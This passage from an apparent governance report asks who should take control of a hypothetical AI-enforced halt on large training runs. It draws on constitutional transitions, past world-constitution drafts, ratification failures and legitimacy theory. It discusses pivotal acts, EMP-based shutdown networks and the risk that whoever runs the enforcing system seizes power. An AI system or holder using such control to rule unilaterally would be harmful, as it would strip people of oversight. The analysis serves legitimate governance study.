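Andrew Arato, a political theorist at the New School, has spent years on a similar problem, which is how a country can replace its constitution when nobody yet has the authority to write a new one. His answer has two stages. The old rulers and their opponents first negotiate an interim constitution with rules for making the final one. Voters then elect an assembly, which writes the final constitution within limits that a court enforces. In *The Round Tables* (2019), Arato argues that only South Africa has carried out the full process.

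South Africa's white minority government and the African National Congress (ANC), Nelson Mandela's party, disagreed about who should write the constitution. The ANC wanted an elected assembly, which it expected to dominate. The government feared that such an assembly would leave the white minority unprotected. But a constitution written by the parties alone would have come from people most South Africans had never been able to vote for.

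The parties resolved this in 1993 by agreeing on an interim constitution with 34 principles that the final one had to respect, such as regular elections, independent courts and powers for the provinces. A council drawn from the negotiating parties supervised the government, including parts of its control over the police and army, until the election of April 1994. The new parliament's two chambers then sat together as a Constitutional Assembly of 490 members, which had two years to pass a text by a two-thirds majority (327 votes). The ANC had 312, so it needed support from other parties. If the assembly deadlocked, a panel of experts would look for a compromise. After that, a simple majority could put a text to a referendum, where it would need 60%. If it failed, the country would elect a new assembly. The interim constitution stayed in force throughout, so a failure would not have left the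 country without law.

Members of the public sent in about two million submissions, most of them petitions. The assembly passed its text in May 1996. In September the new Constitutional Court refused to certify it, partly because it gave the provinces substantially less power than the interim constitution had. The assembly revised the text within about five weeks, and the court approved it in December.

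Arato credits this process with helping the constitution survive for more than twenty years, including the presidency of Jacob Zuma, who challenged it in a populist style. He thinks the public's part in the second stage makes it hard to dismiss the constitution as a deal between elites. One country's experience can't prove this, and he acknowledges that Mandela's commitment mattered too. Hungary's negotiators, by contrast, wrote an interim constitution in 1989 without rules for making a final one, and an attempt to write one failed in 1996. In 2010 the Fidesz party won 53% of the votes, which the electoral law turned into 67% of the seats. That was enough to change the constitution, and Fidesz wrote a new one alone. In a global assembly, a strongly degressive seat rule could give a coalition the same advantage.

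### Interim custody of the enforcing system

The two-stage model also helps answer the objection that there is no global people. Sieyès's and Schmitt's theories required a people whose will came before all law. In Arato's version, no one can speak for the people as a whole, and authority comes from several bodies that share the work and check one another. Billions of people could take part without feeling like one nation.

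In the running case, the holder and governments would first negotiate an interim agreement. It would name a custodian for the enforcing system, perhaps the Security Council or a new technical body, and allow it to detect and stop forbidden runs but not to raise the limit above 10^24 operations. The holder could then give up its access to the electricity grids, before anyone else had it. South Africa did something comparable when it dismantled its six nuclear bombs before majority rule. The agreement would also set principles for the assembly to respect, for example that no single country may control a superintelligence, and name judges to enforce them. These judges could come from the International Court of Justice, since UN members already elect its judges.

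The weak point is that the custodian stays in office for as long as the assembly fails to agree. Arato warns against loopholes that let an interim arrangement become permanent, as happened in Hungary. In South Africa, a final deadlock would have meant new elections, so the governing parties could have lost power by blocking an agreement. A deadlock over AI should likewise remove the custodian from office, and a successor named in the interim agreement should continue the halt.

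Arato thinks the model strictly suits only transitions from dictatorship in which the opposition is too weak to make a revolution, though principles such as inclusion and publicity apply more widely. Occupied Iraq adopted parts of it, but the assembly there never got a final vote on the constitution, and Arato calls the result the model's most pathological case. The holder resembles the occupiers in Iraq more than South Africa's last white government, which negotiated under pressure from strikes, protests and sanctions. Nobody can put that kind of pressure on a holder with a working enforcing system. The custodian should therefore take over the system when the interim agreement comes into force, before the assembly meets, so that the holder can't take back its promise if it dislikes what the assembly decides.

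## What past attempts at a world constitution achieved

Since 1945, private groups have written several constitutions for the world, but no national government has ratified any of them. The drafters wanted to take nuclear weapons away from competing states and had to decide who would control them instead. Someone who holds power after an AI-enforced halt and wants to give it up faces much the same problem.

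A constitution can fail in drafting, if the assembly deadlocks or writes something few people want. It can fail at ratification, if the people whose approval it needs reject or ignore it. It can also fail in enforcement, if nobody can make powerful states obey it. The world drafts never reached a real vote. Drafts from national and European assemblies with an official mandate did, and their experience shows what problems a better-supported attempt might face.

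### The Chicago draft of 1948

In September 1945, a few weeks after Hiroshima, a group at the University of Chicago planned a Committee to Frame a World Constitution. The university had hosted the wartime laboratory that built the first nuclear reactor. The university's head, Robert Hutchins, became the committee's president, and its secretary was Giuseppe Antonio Borgese, an Italian writer who had left Mussolini's Italy. In a discussion reprinted in The Great Ideas' *The Making of World Government* (2023), Rexford Tugwell, a member who had served in Franklin Roosevelt's administration, dismissed the United Nations as periodic meetings of sovereign nations. He thought only a real world government could make sure the bomb never went off.

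The preamble of *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues, 1948) has governments surrender their arms to a Federal Republic of the World. All eleven signers worked in the United States or Canada. The philosopher Richard McKeon, the drafting committee's first chairman, refused to sign.

Under the draft, voters would elect one delegate for each million people to a Federal Convention, which would have about 8,200 members at today's population. It would meet for thirty days every third year to elect a president and a council of 99. The draft divides the world into nine regions with nine council seats each, and worldwide organisations nominate candidates for the other eighteen. India's region would have as many regional seats as the one centred on the United States, although India now has four times as many people as the United States.

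A Chamber of Guardians, made up of the president and six council members who serve for three years, controls armed force. At most two of the seven may come from the same region, and serving officers may not join. The Guardians have the final say on technical and strategic matters and may keep their decisions secret. A general staff and an institute of technology help them decide how many weapons each state's militia may have and how advanced those weapons may be. Only the world government may make weapons beyond these limits.

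Setting these levels is very similar to setting the limit on training runs, and the draft would be a bad model for it. The ceiling binds the states, but the world government can still build what it forbids them to build. The draft requires no special majority to change the levels, so four Guardians could presumably raise them in secret. Under the same rules in the running case, four people could let the world government train a model far above 10^24 operations.

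Another clause makes capture easier by letting four Guardians remove a colleague. A Guardian loses office if a majority of the chamber expects a rebellion in the Guardian's region, unless the other Guardians unanimously decide otherwise.

The rules on emergencies are much more careful. Two-thirds of the council and two-thirds of the sixty judges on the highest tribunal must agree to declare one, and it lapses after six months unless they renew it by the same majorities. Thirty-four council members could end an emergency by refusing to renew it. Automatic expiry suits emergency powers but not a halt, which should continue by default. The procedure for amending the constitution is a better model for lifting the halt. An amendment needs a two-thirds majority in the council, the tribunal and then the Federal Convention, and after an early first opportunity the convention can vote on amendments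 only every ninth year.

The draft also reflects who wrote it. It distinguishes a citizen from "a ward and pupil of the World Commonwealth", and lets the world government administer territories "immature for self-government". India had become independent only months before the draft appeared, and much of Africa was still under colonial rule. It is hard to imagine people there ratifying these provisions, and a committee that included some of them would probably not have written them.

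The committee published a monthly journal, *Common Cause*, from 1947 until 1951, the year Hutchins left the university. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, the *Saturday Review of Literature* and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* both reprinted the draft, but the committee never produced a second one. Wofford (1955) reported in *One Worlders* that the committee had meant the draft only as a seed that might "take a thousand years to grow". The committee had no procedure for adopting it, and by 1948 the Cold War had made agreement between Washington and Moscow very unlikely.

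### Tennessee and the Peoples' World Convention

Other campaigners wanted an assembly with elected members. According to The Harvard Crimson's *M.P.'s Plan for World Constitution Receives Airing Here in September*, Henry Usborne, a young Labour member of the British Parliament, toured the United States to promote an unofficial World Constituent Assembly planned for Geneva in 1950. Supporters of the convention that followed included Albert Einstein, Albert Camus and Thomas Mann.

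In *Plan for Representation in World Constituent Assembly at Geneva, 1950*, the Nashville lawyer Fyke Farmer worked out how Americans could take part. He thought that power over war and peace could come only from the people, so treaties between governments could not create a world authority. Each nation would elect one delegate per million people. The United States would have 131, and state legislatures would pass laws to hold the elections. Farmer supplied a specimen bill for them.

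Some details of Farmer's plan are sensible. A candidate would need a petition with 500 signatures, and members of Congress and federal officials could not stand because their jobs tied them to official policy. Delegates would earn a US senator's salary. The constitution would have no legal force in the United States until an elected convention there ratified it. The financing was less sensible. Because Farmer did not expect governments to pay at first, the organisers would sell bonds redeemable in the currency of the future world government, so buyers would be repaid only if the assembly succeeded.

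Farmer's plan allotted Tennessee three delegates. The state held an election and, according to Wofford, sent two. No other American state elected any. The convention met in Geneva from 30 December 1950 to 5 January 1951. According to one account, 500 people from 45 countries attended, but Wofford thought attendance was so poor that a movement meant to ignore national governments "was itself largely ignored". Both accounts could be right if most of those present represented private organisations or only themselves. The meeting produced no constitution, and so no provisions on weapons, though Farmer wanted the assembly to abolish war by law.

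Farmer had expected the elections to create a moral opinion that would eventually win over many governments. This required elections in many places, but legislators had little reason to pay for one that might have no effect. A holder could give them a reason by promising in advance to carry out the result, and it could also provide the money. Paying a thousand delegates a senator's present salary of $174,000 for two years would cost $348 million, far less than one large AI data centre.

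### Clark and Sohn's revised Charter

Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer, and Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor, tried instead to work through governments. *World Peace Through World Law* (1958) rewrites the UN Charter article by article. Their version bases votes in the General Assembly on population, with a cap on the largest countries. It replaces the Security Council with an Executive Council, in which China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States are permanent members and no member has a veto.

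Wofford quotes Clark's reasoning from an earlier book: "No stable peace without disarmament; no disarmament without limited world government." The world government would be limited because Clark and Sohn wanted to leave nearly everything except war to national governments. Their plan therefore resembles returning power to those governments, except that a reformed UN would hold the power over war. States would cut their forces by a tenth each year for ten years while UN inspectors checked each step. At the end only a UN Peace Force of 200,000 to 600,000 professionals would remain, with no more than 3% of them from any one country.

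This plan treats nuclear weapons more carefully than any of the others. The Peace Force would not normally have them. A separate UN authority would keep a stock, and could release weapons to the force only if the General Assembly found that somebody had used nuclear weapons or was about to. Similarly, a holder that could not destroy the wider power could keep it separate from the system that enforces the halt. But the stock would still exist, and anyone who captured both bodies would have it.

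The plan had some indirect success. In September 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union issued a joint statement of principles for general disarmament, including staged cuts, international inspection and a UN peace force. But the Americans wanted inspectors to check the weapons a country kept as well as the ones it destroyed, because a count of destroyed missiles doesn't reveal how many are left. The Soviet government regarded checks on the remaining weapons as spying, and no disarmament treaty followed.

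The holder in the running case has already settled this dispute by putting its sensors at every large computing site. That removes the obstacle that stalled the 1961 talks, but ratification remains an obstacle. Clark and Sohn's Charter needed ratification by five-sixths of the world's nations, including all the largest ones, so either superpower could block it by not ratifying it.

### The Constitution for the Federation of Earth

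The longest-running attempt began in 1958, when the American economist Thane Read started collecting signatures for a world constitutional convention. Martin Luther King Jr., Bertrand Russell and the president of Pakistan endorsed the campaign, whose organisers later became the World Constitution and Parliament Association. In 1968 about 200 people from 27 countries met in Interlaken, Switzerland, and then in Wolfach, West Germany, where they appointed a drafting commission. A later assembly adopted the Constitution for the Federation of Earth at Innsbruck, Austria, in 1977.

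The preamble, which Countercurrents (2018) reprints, says the abuse of science and technology has brought humanity close to disaster, and calls security through military defence "a total illusion". States joining the federation hand over their weapons of mass destruction to a disarmament agency. A parliament with three houses makes the laws. Another agency keeps a register of important new technologies and assesses their likely effects, which few constitutions provide for. According to World Federalist Movement – Canada's *Constitution for the Federation of Earth*, the five-member presidium that heads the executive has no veto and no power over the police, who are non-military and use non-lethal means as far as possible.

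These are good protections against a despotic world government, but they leave it unclear how such a police force could disarm a nuclear state that refused. The association had already run into this problem when its emergency council issued a "First Decree for the Protection of Life" at a meeting in Santa Barbara, California, that began in December 1971. The decree outlawed nuclear and biological weapons and attracted 229 signatures from 54 countries, but the nuclear states kept their weapons.

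No country had ratified the constitution by 2024. The Union of International Associations' *Global strategies* lists further sessions of the assembly and three sessions of a Provisional World Parliament in the 1980s, whose members drafted laws for the proposed federation. *21 october 2025* (oneworlddigest, 2025) reproduces a statement in which Glen Martin, a leading advocate of the constitution, called the transition the movement's greatest challenge. He proposes a commission to develop the disarmament agency, which seems to assume that states would hand over their weapons.

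This constitution might be the best suited to an AI-enforced halt. Its police were too weak to disarm armies, but a system can shut down a training run without lethal force or an army. The constitution also gave the executive no control over enforcement, which would be a sound rule for whoever controlled the shutdown system.

### The Global Assembly of 2021

The Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis was much more modest, as its organisers claimed no authority to make law. They are the only group described here that tried to recruit a representative sample of humanity.

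The organisers used a computer to pick 100 points on a map of where people live, with crowded places more likely to be picked. Local organisations near each point then approached several people, often in the street, and recruited a pool of a few hundred. A second lottery chose 100 members from this pool so that the group roughly matched the world's population in age, sex, education and views on climate change. Members met online for about 68 hours between October and December. Local hosts helped with internet access and translation, so someone who could not read could take part. The organisers paid members about $600 each and raised the money from several funders, including the Scottish government.

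The assembly's members wrote a People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth. It called on governments to honour the Paris climate agreement, share the burden fairly and make the severe destruction of ecosystems a crime. The organisers presented it in Glasgow at the start of COP26, the UN climate conference, while members were still meeting. António Guterres praised the project, but the assembly had no formal place in the talks, and there is little sign that it changed what governments agreed.

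The assembly showed that a group can find and convene a reasonable cross-section of the world's people within months, though it was less successful politically. Its members discussed a subject on which scientists had already written thousands of pages for the public, whereas people deciding whether to lift a halt would have to judge technical evidence that only a few specialists understand, some of it secret. One hundred people are also too few to represent small minorities, and with only 68 hours of discussion, the members depended heavily on the briefing material.

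Some of the organisers have since campaigned for a permanent global citizens' assembly, with encouragement from Brazil before it hosted the 2025 climate talks. No global assembly on AI with members chosen by lot seems to have taken place. The closest efforts were narrower. In 2023 Meta held a forum on AI chatbots with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and in 2024 Belgium asked sixty randomly chosen residents for their views on AI. Both were advisory, and neither considered who should control superintelligence.

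### Assemblies with a mandate

Official assemblies have had much better access to power, yet most of the recent ones below still failed.

| Assembly | Who chose the drafters | Approval needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, 1787 | State legislatures | Conventions in 9 of 13 states | In force from 1789 |
| European Union, 2002–2005 | Governments, parliaments and EU institutions | All 25 member states | France 54.7% against, the Netherlands 61.5% against |
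| Iceland, 2010–2013 | Voters, then parliament | Two successive parliaments | About two-thirds in favour in an advisory vote, but never adopted |
| Chile, 2022 | Voters | Referendum | 61.9% against |
| Chile, 2023 | Voters, with a draft from experts | Referendum | 55.8% against |

The Philadelphia convention succeeded partly because it changed the rule for its own approval. Under the Articles of Confederation, any amendment needed approval from all thirteen state legislatures. Rhode Island had already used this rule to block a federal import duty, and it sent nobody to Philadelphia. The convention wrote that nine states would be enough to establish the new constitution among themselves, and that elected conventions would decide instead of the legislatures, which stood to lose power. New Hampshire became the ninth state in June 1788. New York followed in July by 30 votes to 27, when staying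 out would have left it alone between members of the new union. Rhode Island held out until May 1790 and then joined by 34 votes to 32, after the US Senate had passed a bill to cut off its trade.

The European constitutional treaty could not take effect unless every member state ratified it. Governments signed it in October 2004, and Spanish voters approved it by a large margin, but French and Dutch voters rejected it within four days of each other in 2005. Governments then put most of its contents into the Treaty of Lisbon, which every country except Ireland ratified through its parliament without a referendum. Irish voters approved it only on the second vote. The Treaty of Lisbon came into force in 2009, but many people felt that their governments had overruled them.

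If each of 25 countries has a 95% chance of ratifying a text, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them ratify it is about 28%. With the 193 members of the UN, the chance is about one in 20,000. Real decisions aren't independent, but a global constitution that needs every state's approval still has almost no chance of being ratified.

Iceland's attempt at a new constitution failed in parliament. After the 2008 banking collapse, voters elected 25 citizens to write a draft. The Supreme Court annulled the election over technical faults, and parliament then appointed almost the same people as a council. They finished in four months, posting drafts online and taking public comments. In October 2012, about two-thirds of those who voted in a referendum wanted the draft to be the basis of a new constitution, on a turnout of just under half. To take effect, it needed parliament's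 approval both before and after a general election, but members let the session run out without a final vote. The referendum was advisory and set no deadline, and the draft, which would have reduced the power of some rural districts and the fishing industry, had powerful opponents.

Chile twice failed to adopt a new constitution because the majority in each drafting assembly could write the text without its opponents, whose support it later needed in a referendum. In 2020, 78% of voters backed writing a new constitution. Fewer than half of those eligible then voted for the members of the convention, which ended up well to the left of the country. Articles needed a two-thirds vote, which the convention could reach without the right, and its draft had 388 of them, on subjects from Indigenous justice to the rights of nature. Voting in the final referendum was compulsory, so about 86% turned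 out, including millions who hadn't voted in the convention's election, and the draft was rejected. In the second attempt, parties of the right won about two-thirds of the seats and added conservative provisions to a more moderate draft by experts. Voters rejected that draft too.

### What would recur if the holder backed the assembly

The draft world constitutions all asked armed states to obey a government that did not yet exist, a problem that a holder's support would largely solve. A working enforcement system would make a constitution's rules on dangerous AI effective from the first day. National governments would still have to enforce everything else, at least after a narrow halt. If the assembly added a world tax or a bill of rights, a state could ignore either as easily as the nuclear powers ignored the decree from Santa Barbara. The holder could use its wider power to force compliance,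 but then it would be ruling the world through the assembly's text.

There would also be a new problem of enforcing the constitution against whoever controlled the enforcing system. The Chicago committee's answer was the threat of impeachment, which needs three-quarters of the council and three-quarters of the tribunal, followed by a ruling from the court. Guardians who could turn off any large computing site might not wait for the result. It would be better for someone outside the assembly to hold the system in the interim, provided that the custodian couldn't change its orders alone.

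Governments would be much less likely to ignore an assembly at ratification if its decisions settled who ran the halt, but its constitution could still be rejected. French and Dutch voters weighed their own governments, unemployment and EU enlargement along with the EU's constitutional treaty, and a global referendum would attract local grievances in the same way. The holder could copy the Philadelphia convention's rule that nine of thirteen states were enough to ratify, which would mean 134 of the UN's members. But that rule bound only the states that ratified, at least at first, and a halt that bound only those states would fail. The remaining 59 would therefore have to obey a constitution they had refused. Holding them to the existing limit of 10^24 operations is easier to defend than imposing anything new, because that limit already applies to them.

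The holder could also pressure states to ratify, as the US Senate did in 1790 when it passed a bill to cut off trade with Rhode Island. In the running case, the holder could do much more harm because it has access to the electricity grids, so a yes vote would be free only if the holder had already given up that access. Ratification should also go to voters or specially elected conventions, with a fixed date, so that a parliament can't block the text by never holding a final vote, as Iceland's did with the 2011 draft constitution.

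Drafting could go worse for an assembly that decided the future of AI. The members of the Chicago committee and the Interlaken convention mostly agreed with one another before they began, because only enthusiasts came. An assembly on AI would attract every government, company and religion with a stake in the result, and the more it could decide, the harder they would fight to control it. Chile's experience suggests two precautions. However members are selected, the process should involve the same people who will vote on the result, so a low-turnout election should not be followed by a compulsory referendum. No single bloc should be able to pass articles alone, and a two-thirds rule does not guarantee this if one side wins two-thirds of the seats.

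A narrow mandate would help such an assembly most. The Chicago committee prescribed a world calendar and a standard language as well as the control of weapons, and Chile's first convention proposed 388 articles, each of which could lose votes. An assembly that decided only who may lift the halt, by what vote, and who may replace the custodian could write a text of a few pages. If voters rejected it, the existing limit would stay in force, as Chile's old constitution did.

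## Who may choose the recipient, and what makes it legitimate

An assembly with a narrow mandate could write a short constitution for the halt, but somebody would have to call it, decide who sits in it and promise to carry out its decisions. After an AI-enforced halt, the holder would probably do this, and choosing who runs the halt next is a use of the power the holder wants to give up. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes the same problem for a project that builds the first AGI and quickly outpaces everyone else. The project might give power back to others, "but that would be the project's choice".

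In the running case, choosing the Security Council would favour its five permanent members, and choosing an assembly with seats in proportion to population would favour India and China. The holder could ask the whole world to vote on the recipient, but it would still be deciding who may vote and how to count the votes.

### The boundary problem

A group can't settle its own membership by democratic vote, because somebody must already have decided who may take part in that vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, a name that comes from a 1983 essay by Frederick Whelan.

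In Ireland, for example, no vote could settle whether the whole island should decide its future together or the six north-eastern counties should decide for themselves. In the 1918 election, Sinn Féin, which wanted independence, won 73 of Ireland's 105 seats in the British Parliament, but most voters in the six counties wanted to stay in the United Kingdom. Ireland should have left as a whole if it was one people, but split, as it did in 1921, if the six counties could decide for themselves.

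In 2007 the philosopher Robert Goodin examined the popular principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Who is affected depends on what the group decides, and that depends on who is in the group. Goodin concluded that the principle only makes sense if it includes everyone who might be affected, which in practice means giving almost everyone a vote on almost everything. This seems absurd for a town's parking rules but quite reasonable for lifting a halt, since a mistake could kill anyone on Earth.

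The boundary problem is easier here than in most cases, because it is hard to defend leaving any living person out of the decision to lift the halt. But Goodin's principle doesn't settle whether to count people or countries, who speaks for children, or who calls the vote. Somebody has to take the first step before any vote has authorized it, and there are at least four views about who should take it and when.

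### The holder trusts its own judgement

One alignment researcher who expects a pivotal act to be necessary would leave the choice to whoever carries it out. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to do the job, but since none exists, he thinks it falls to whoever is in a position to do it. He agrees that a small group must not decide how the future goes. He thinks it would be a tragedy for any society today to fix its morals for all time, just as it would have been for the ancient Romans. He therefore thinks the group should end the immediate danger and then pass the larger questions to a process that leaves room for moral progress.

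He gives three reasons for thinking this would go well. Once nobody can destroy the world tomorrow, people can take their time. A group that can align a powerful AI system must be unusually competent and sane, which he thinks goes with a willingness to give up power. He also says serious alignment researchers already agree it shouldn't matter who does the job, because anyone doing it properly would reach much the same outcome.

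The existing proposals are evidence against that last claim. Scher and colleagues would put the halt under the United States and China, while the plan for an Intelsat for AGI gives the United States a majority and leaves China out at first. Both groups fear an AI takeover and permanent rule by a few people, yet they chose very different recipients, so it would matter a good deal which of them advised the holder.

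Competence is also weak evidence of restraint. The engineers who align a system may work for a company or government whose leaders plan to keep power. Outsiders could not check the holder's intentions, and a holder who meant to stay in power would make the same promises as one who meant to leave.

### Many institutions act together

Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) explores how to avoid having a single holder of power. Critch accepts that humanity needs a large change of course, but he wants many institutions to bring it about together, which he calls a pivotal process. His example is an "AI immune system", which combines a far more secure internet with a network of devices that can send out an electromagnetic pulse to shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. If one institution imposed this system on the world, it would be a pivotal act. If several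 companies designed and built the devices and each state installed them on its own territory, nobody would have the whole system to give up.

Critch thinks coordination is safer than a lab acting alone because the change can happen piece by piece. He also thinks it is easier, because a lab that plans to act alone frightens its rivals into hurrying and has to hire people willing to violate other companies' property and other states' borders. He doesn't claim humanity will succeed at coordinating.

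Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his own example to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that nobody could tell whether Critch's plan was less frightening until Critch made it more specific. Yudkowsky's questions are fair. Even if the equipment is divided among states, somebody has to define a rogue AI, and the definition, like a limit on training runs, has to be much the same everywhere.

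A pivotal process would still have an advantage, because no single institution could switch off everyone else's computers. But it has to replace a unilateral halt, so it comes too late for the case in this report, where the halt has already happened.

### A convention before anyone is dominant

The plan for an American-led convention during a one-month pause depends heavily on timing. A panel of experts, guided by technical and economic measures, would declare that very fast AI progress was about to begin. The declaration should come late enough for politicians to take the danger seriously, but before any country has far more power than the others. Other countries could then still threaten to steal the leading models, withhold chipmaking equipment or retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the United States would have reason to listen to them.

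The plan also partly answers the boundary problem, because countries qualify to send delegates by pausing too and not stealing models. Similarly, the 1945 conference that founded the UN was open to states that had declared war on Germany or Japan by 1 March, and Turkey and Egypt did so in the last week of February. But the great powers wrote that rule, and it kept out neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland.

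One objection is that a country in the lead has no reason to pause, because it could win everything by continuing. The plan's author replies that pausing makes theft or a pre-emptive attack less likely, and that political leaders should feel uneasy about a change that might threaten their position. Another objection is that the agreements would not constrain the United States once it had overwhelming power. One reply is that the United States might keep them anyway, but this again relies on the good sense of whoever holds the power. A better reply is that the agreements could require all further AI development to go through an international project. That project would have to be running before any country pulled far ahead.

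The author admits that the plan works best if the transition takes months or a few years. A commenter pointed out that the panel might declare too early that the threshold has been reached, or that governments might wait for an explosion of progress that never comes while other dangers accumulate.

A convention on who should control a halt would have to meet before anyone had a working system to enforce one. After that, the delegates would depend on whoever held the system to carry out their decision.

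### Naming the recipient in advance

A group that plans to enforce a halt could also say beforehand who will take over. Governments, courts and rivals could still object then, and the group would have reason to listen. An early announcement would also give rivals less reason to expect the group to rule forever, which is the fear that worries Critch. Governments would have less chance to bribe or threaten whoever holds power after the halt, because the choice would already be public.

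The United States did something similar in Cuba. In April 1898, as it went to war with Spain over the island, Congress declared that it had no intention of ruling Cuba and would leave the government to the Cuban people once there was peace. American troops occupied the island, but in 1901 Congress made their departure depend on Cuba accepting the Platt Amendment, which let the United States intervene in Cuba and obliged Cuba to provide land for naval bases. Cuba's constitutional convention accepted by 16 votes to 11, and the troops left in May 1902. The United States gave up the right to intervene in 1934, but it still has the base at Guantánamo Bay.

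The 1898 promise determined who took over but not how much power they got. A group planning a halt should therefore publish a list of everything it will hand over or destroy, and promise not to add conditions later.

Another weakness of naming the recipient in advance is that the recipient may change. A government named today might become a dictatorship before the handover. The document could set conditions that the recipient must still meet and name a substitute in case it fails them. As with the test for national inspectors, an independent judge would have to decide whether the recipient meets the conditions.

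### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

No matter how the holder chooses the recipient, the recipient needs the right to rule. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) asked what could give that right to bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the Security Council, and rejected three common answers.

The consent of states isn't enough to make the choice legitimate, because many governments violate their own citizens' rights, and a government with no right to rule has none to pass on. Requiring every state's consent would also give tyrannies a veto. The consent of democracies is worth more, but weak democracies may have little choice, since staying out of the World Trade Organization, for example, would do them too much harm. Their consent also doesn't make the choice legitimate for people who live under other governments. Global democracy would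 need a worldwide public that regularly discusses its common affairs and agrees on which ones to decide together, and Buchanan and Keohane think there isn't one.

They propose three conditions instead. The body must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights. It must provide benefits that people can't otherwise get, and there must be no feasible alternative that is significantly better. It must do roughly what it claims to do, by its own procedures. They presume that a body is illegitimate without the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect rights. Outsiders often can't check directly whether a body meets these conditions, so it must publish information, justify its important decisions, and let outsiders challenge the terms on which it is held accountable.

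| Candidate | Respects basic rights | Better than the alternatives | Does what it claims | Outsiders can challenge its terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National governments | Some persistently don't | Weak at catching split training runs | Varies | In democracies, but mostly only citizens |
| UN Security Council | Mixed record, including the Kosovo camps | Can keep a halt without a new treaty | Mixed record | Any permanent member can block changes |
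| US–China council | No record | Includes the two likeliest rivals | No record | Only the two members can amend the treaty |
| Global assembly | Depends on its text | Can't run a halt itself | No record | Yes, until it dissolves |

The UN has a mixed record. In the 1990s, one of its programmes let Iraq sell oil to buy food while under sanctions, and more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks. Buchanan and Keohane cite the charge that the UN's oversight bodies had not followed their own procedures.

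No candidate meets every condition, but Buchanan and Keohane hold that the more conditions a body meets, the stronger its claim. They would even accept a body that fails one or two if the alternatives are grim and the body has the means and the will to improve. Every holder would want to use this exception, since the alternative to its rule might be extinction. But the requirement to improve limits how long a holder can rely on it. Two years could be reasonable while the holder arranges to leave, but not twenty.

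Buchanan and Keohane designed their standard for weaker institutions than one that would receive power after a halt. The institutions they had in mind don't try to monopolise force, and they need states' consent for major actions. Buchanan and Keohane reject a more demanding idea of legitimacy, which includes a right to coerce, partly because global institutions generally have no coercive power. A body that can shut down computing sites in any country does have that power, so it should meet a higher standard. After a broad halt, the version Keohane later adapted for places with neither a strong government nor a real democratic public might fit better.

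Openness also makes a halt harder to enforce, because publishing exactly how the system detects forbidden runs would help people evade it. The recipient could instead publish every shutdown, complaint and proven mistake, and let inspectors from several countries see the rest. Buchanan and Keohane also want an institution's goals to be open to revision, while a halt should be hard to end. The recipient's rules could let its officials and auditors be replaced easily but make the limit on AI development hard to raise.

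### Counting the people represented

A simpler test of legitimacy is how many people the recipient represents. Forethought uses a version of it to argue that a coalition of democracies should govern the first AGI project. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a gain of eight factors of ten, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only one more. The eight countries it thinks most likely to take part have about 750 million people, roughly one eleventh of the world's population, which matches the second figure.

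Counting the people who share power in orders of magnitude gives strange results as a measure of legitimacy, though. A dictator who shares power with nine friends gains one order of magnitude, about as much as the coalition would gain by including the other 7.4 billion people. The Chinese Communist Party has about 100 million members. If each of them had a real vote, rule by the party would score the same eight orders of magnitude as a democracy of 100 million citizens, even though the party would also rule 1.3 billion people with no vote.

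*Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026), the forum version of the same note, explains that the figures concern moral diversity. With more views among the decision-makers, it is more likely that some of them are thoughtful. Each extra million people plausibly adds fewer new views than the last. But eight rich countries, none with a Muslim or Hindu majority, are probably less diverse than one would expect from their population. Legitimacy also depends on whether the people left out have a reasonable complaint, and representing 750 million people doesn't remove the complaint of the other 7.4 billion.

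Forethought adds that most beings who matter morally will live in the future, so neither arrangement would represent them. This is a good reason to stop anyone from making irreversible decisions, but it doesn't justify leaving out people alive now.

The better argument for a coalition is that it protects against a single ruler. MacAskill and Hadshar suppose that any one democratic leader has a 20% chance of trying to make the project autocratic. If four leaders would all have to agree to do so, the chance falls to 0.2^4, or 0.16%. This assumes that the leaders' choices are independent, but a shared crisis could influence all of them. If a crisis with a 10% chance of happening would raise each leader's chance to 80%, and each has about a 13% chance otherwise, each leader still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that all four try together is about 4%. That is still much lower than 20%,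 and more varied members would probably lower it further.

Equal votes aren't always right either. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (Lefkowitz, 2016) discusses the philosopher Thomas Christiano's view, which implies that a law is illegitimate if people with unequal stakes have equal votes on it. Everyone has a similar stake in whether lifting the halt kills them, so equal votes suit the decision to lift it. The definition of an AI chip matters far more to South Korea than to Tuvalu, so weighted votes might be better for decisions about that definition.

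Forethought's most controversial argument is that global democracy could increase the risk of authoritarian rule. It reports that 64% of people across the 24 countries in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the eight likely members. Pew's headline figure is a median of 31% across the 24 countries, with a range from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. Support for authoritarian rule in the typical country surveyed is therefore no higher than in the likely members taken together.

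The 64% makes sense if countries are weighted by population. India has about 42% of the people in the 24 countries. Counterpoint, a Sri Lankan magazine, lists Pew's figures for several other large countries, including Indonesia (77%), Mexico (71%), Brazil (57%) and the United States (32%). The weighted total comes to 64% if the countries Counterpoint doesn't list average about 40%, which is plausible. Without India, it would fall to about 49%. Weighting by population is the right way to predict a worldwide vote, but the result depends heavily on India, and the survey didn't cover China.

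The question was also about the respondent's own country. Someone who would welcome a strong leader at home might be horrified by a foreigner ruling the world. When Pew Research Center asked people to say in their own words how to improve their democracy, no more than 1% in any country suggested replacing it with something undemocratic. Support for a strong leader at home is therefore weak evidence that a global electorate would vote for a dictator.

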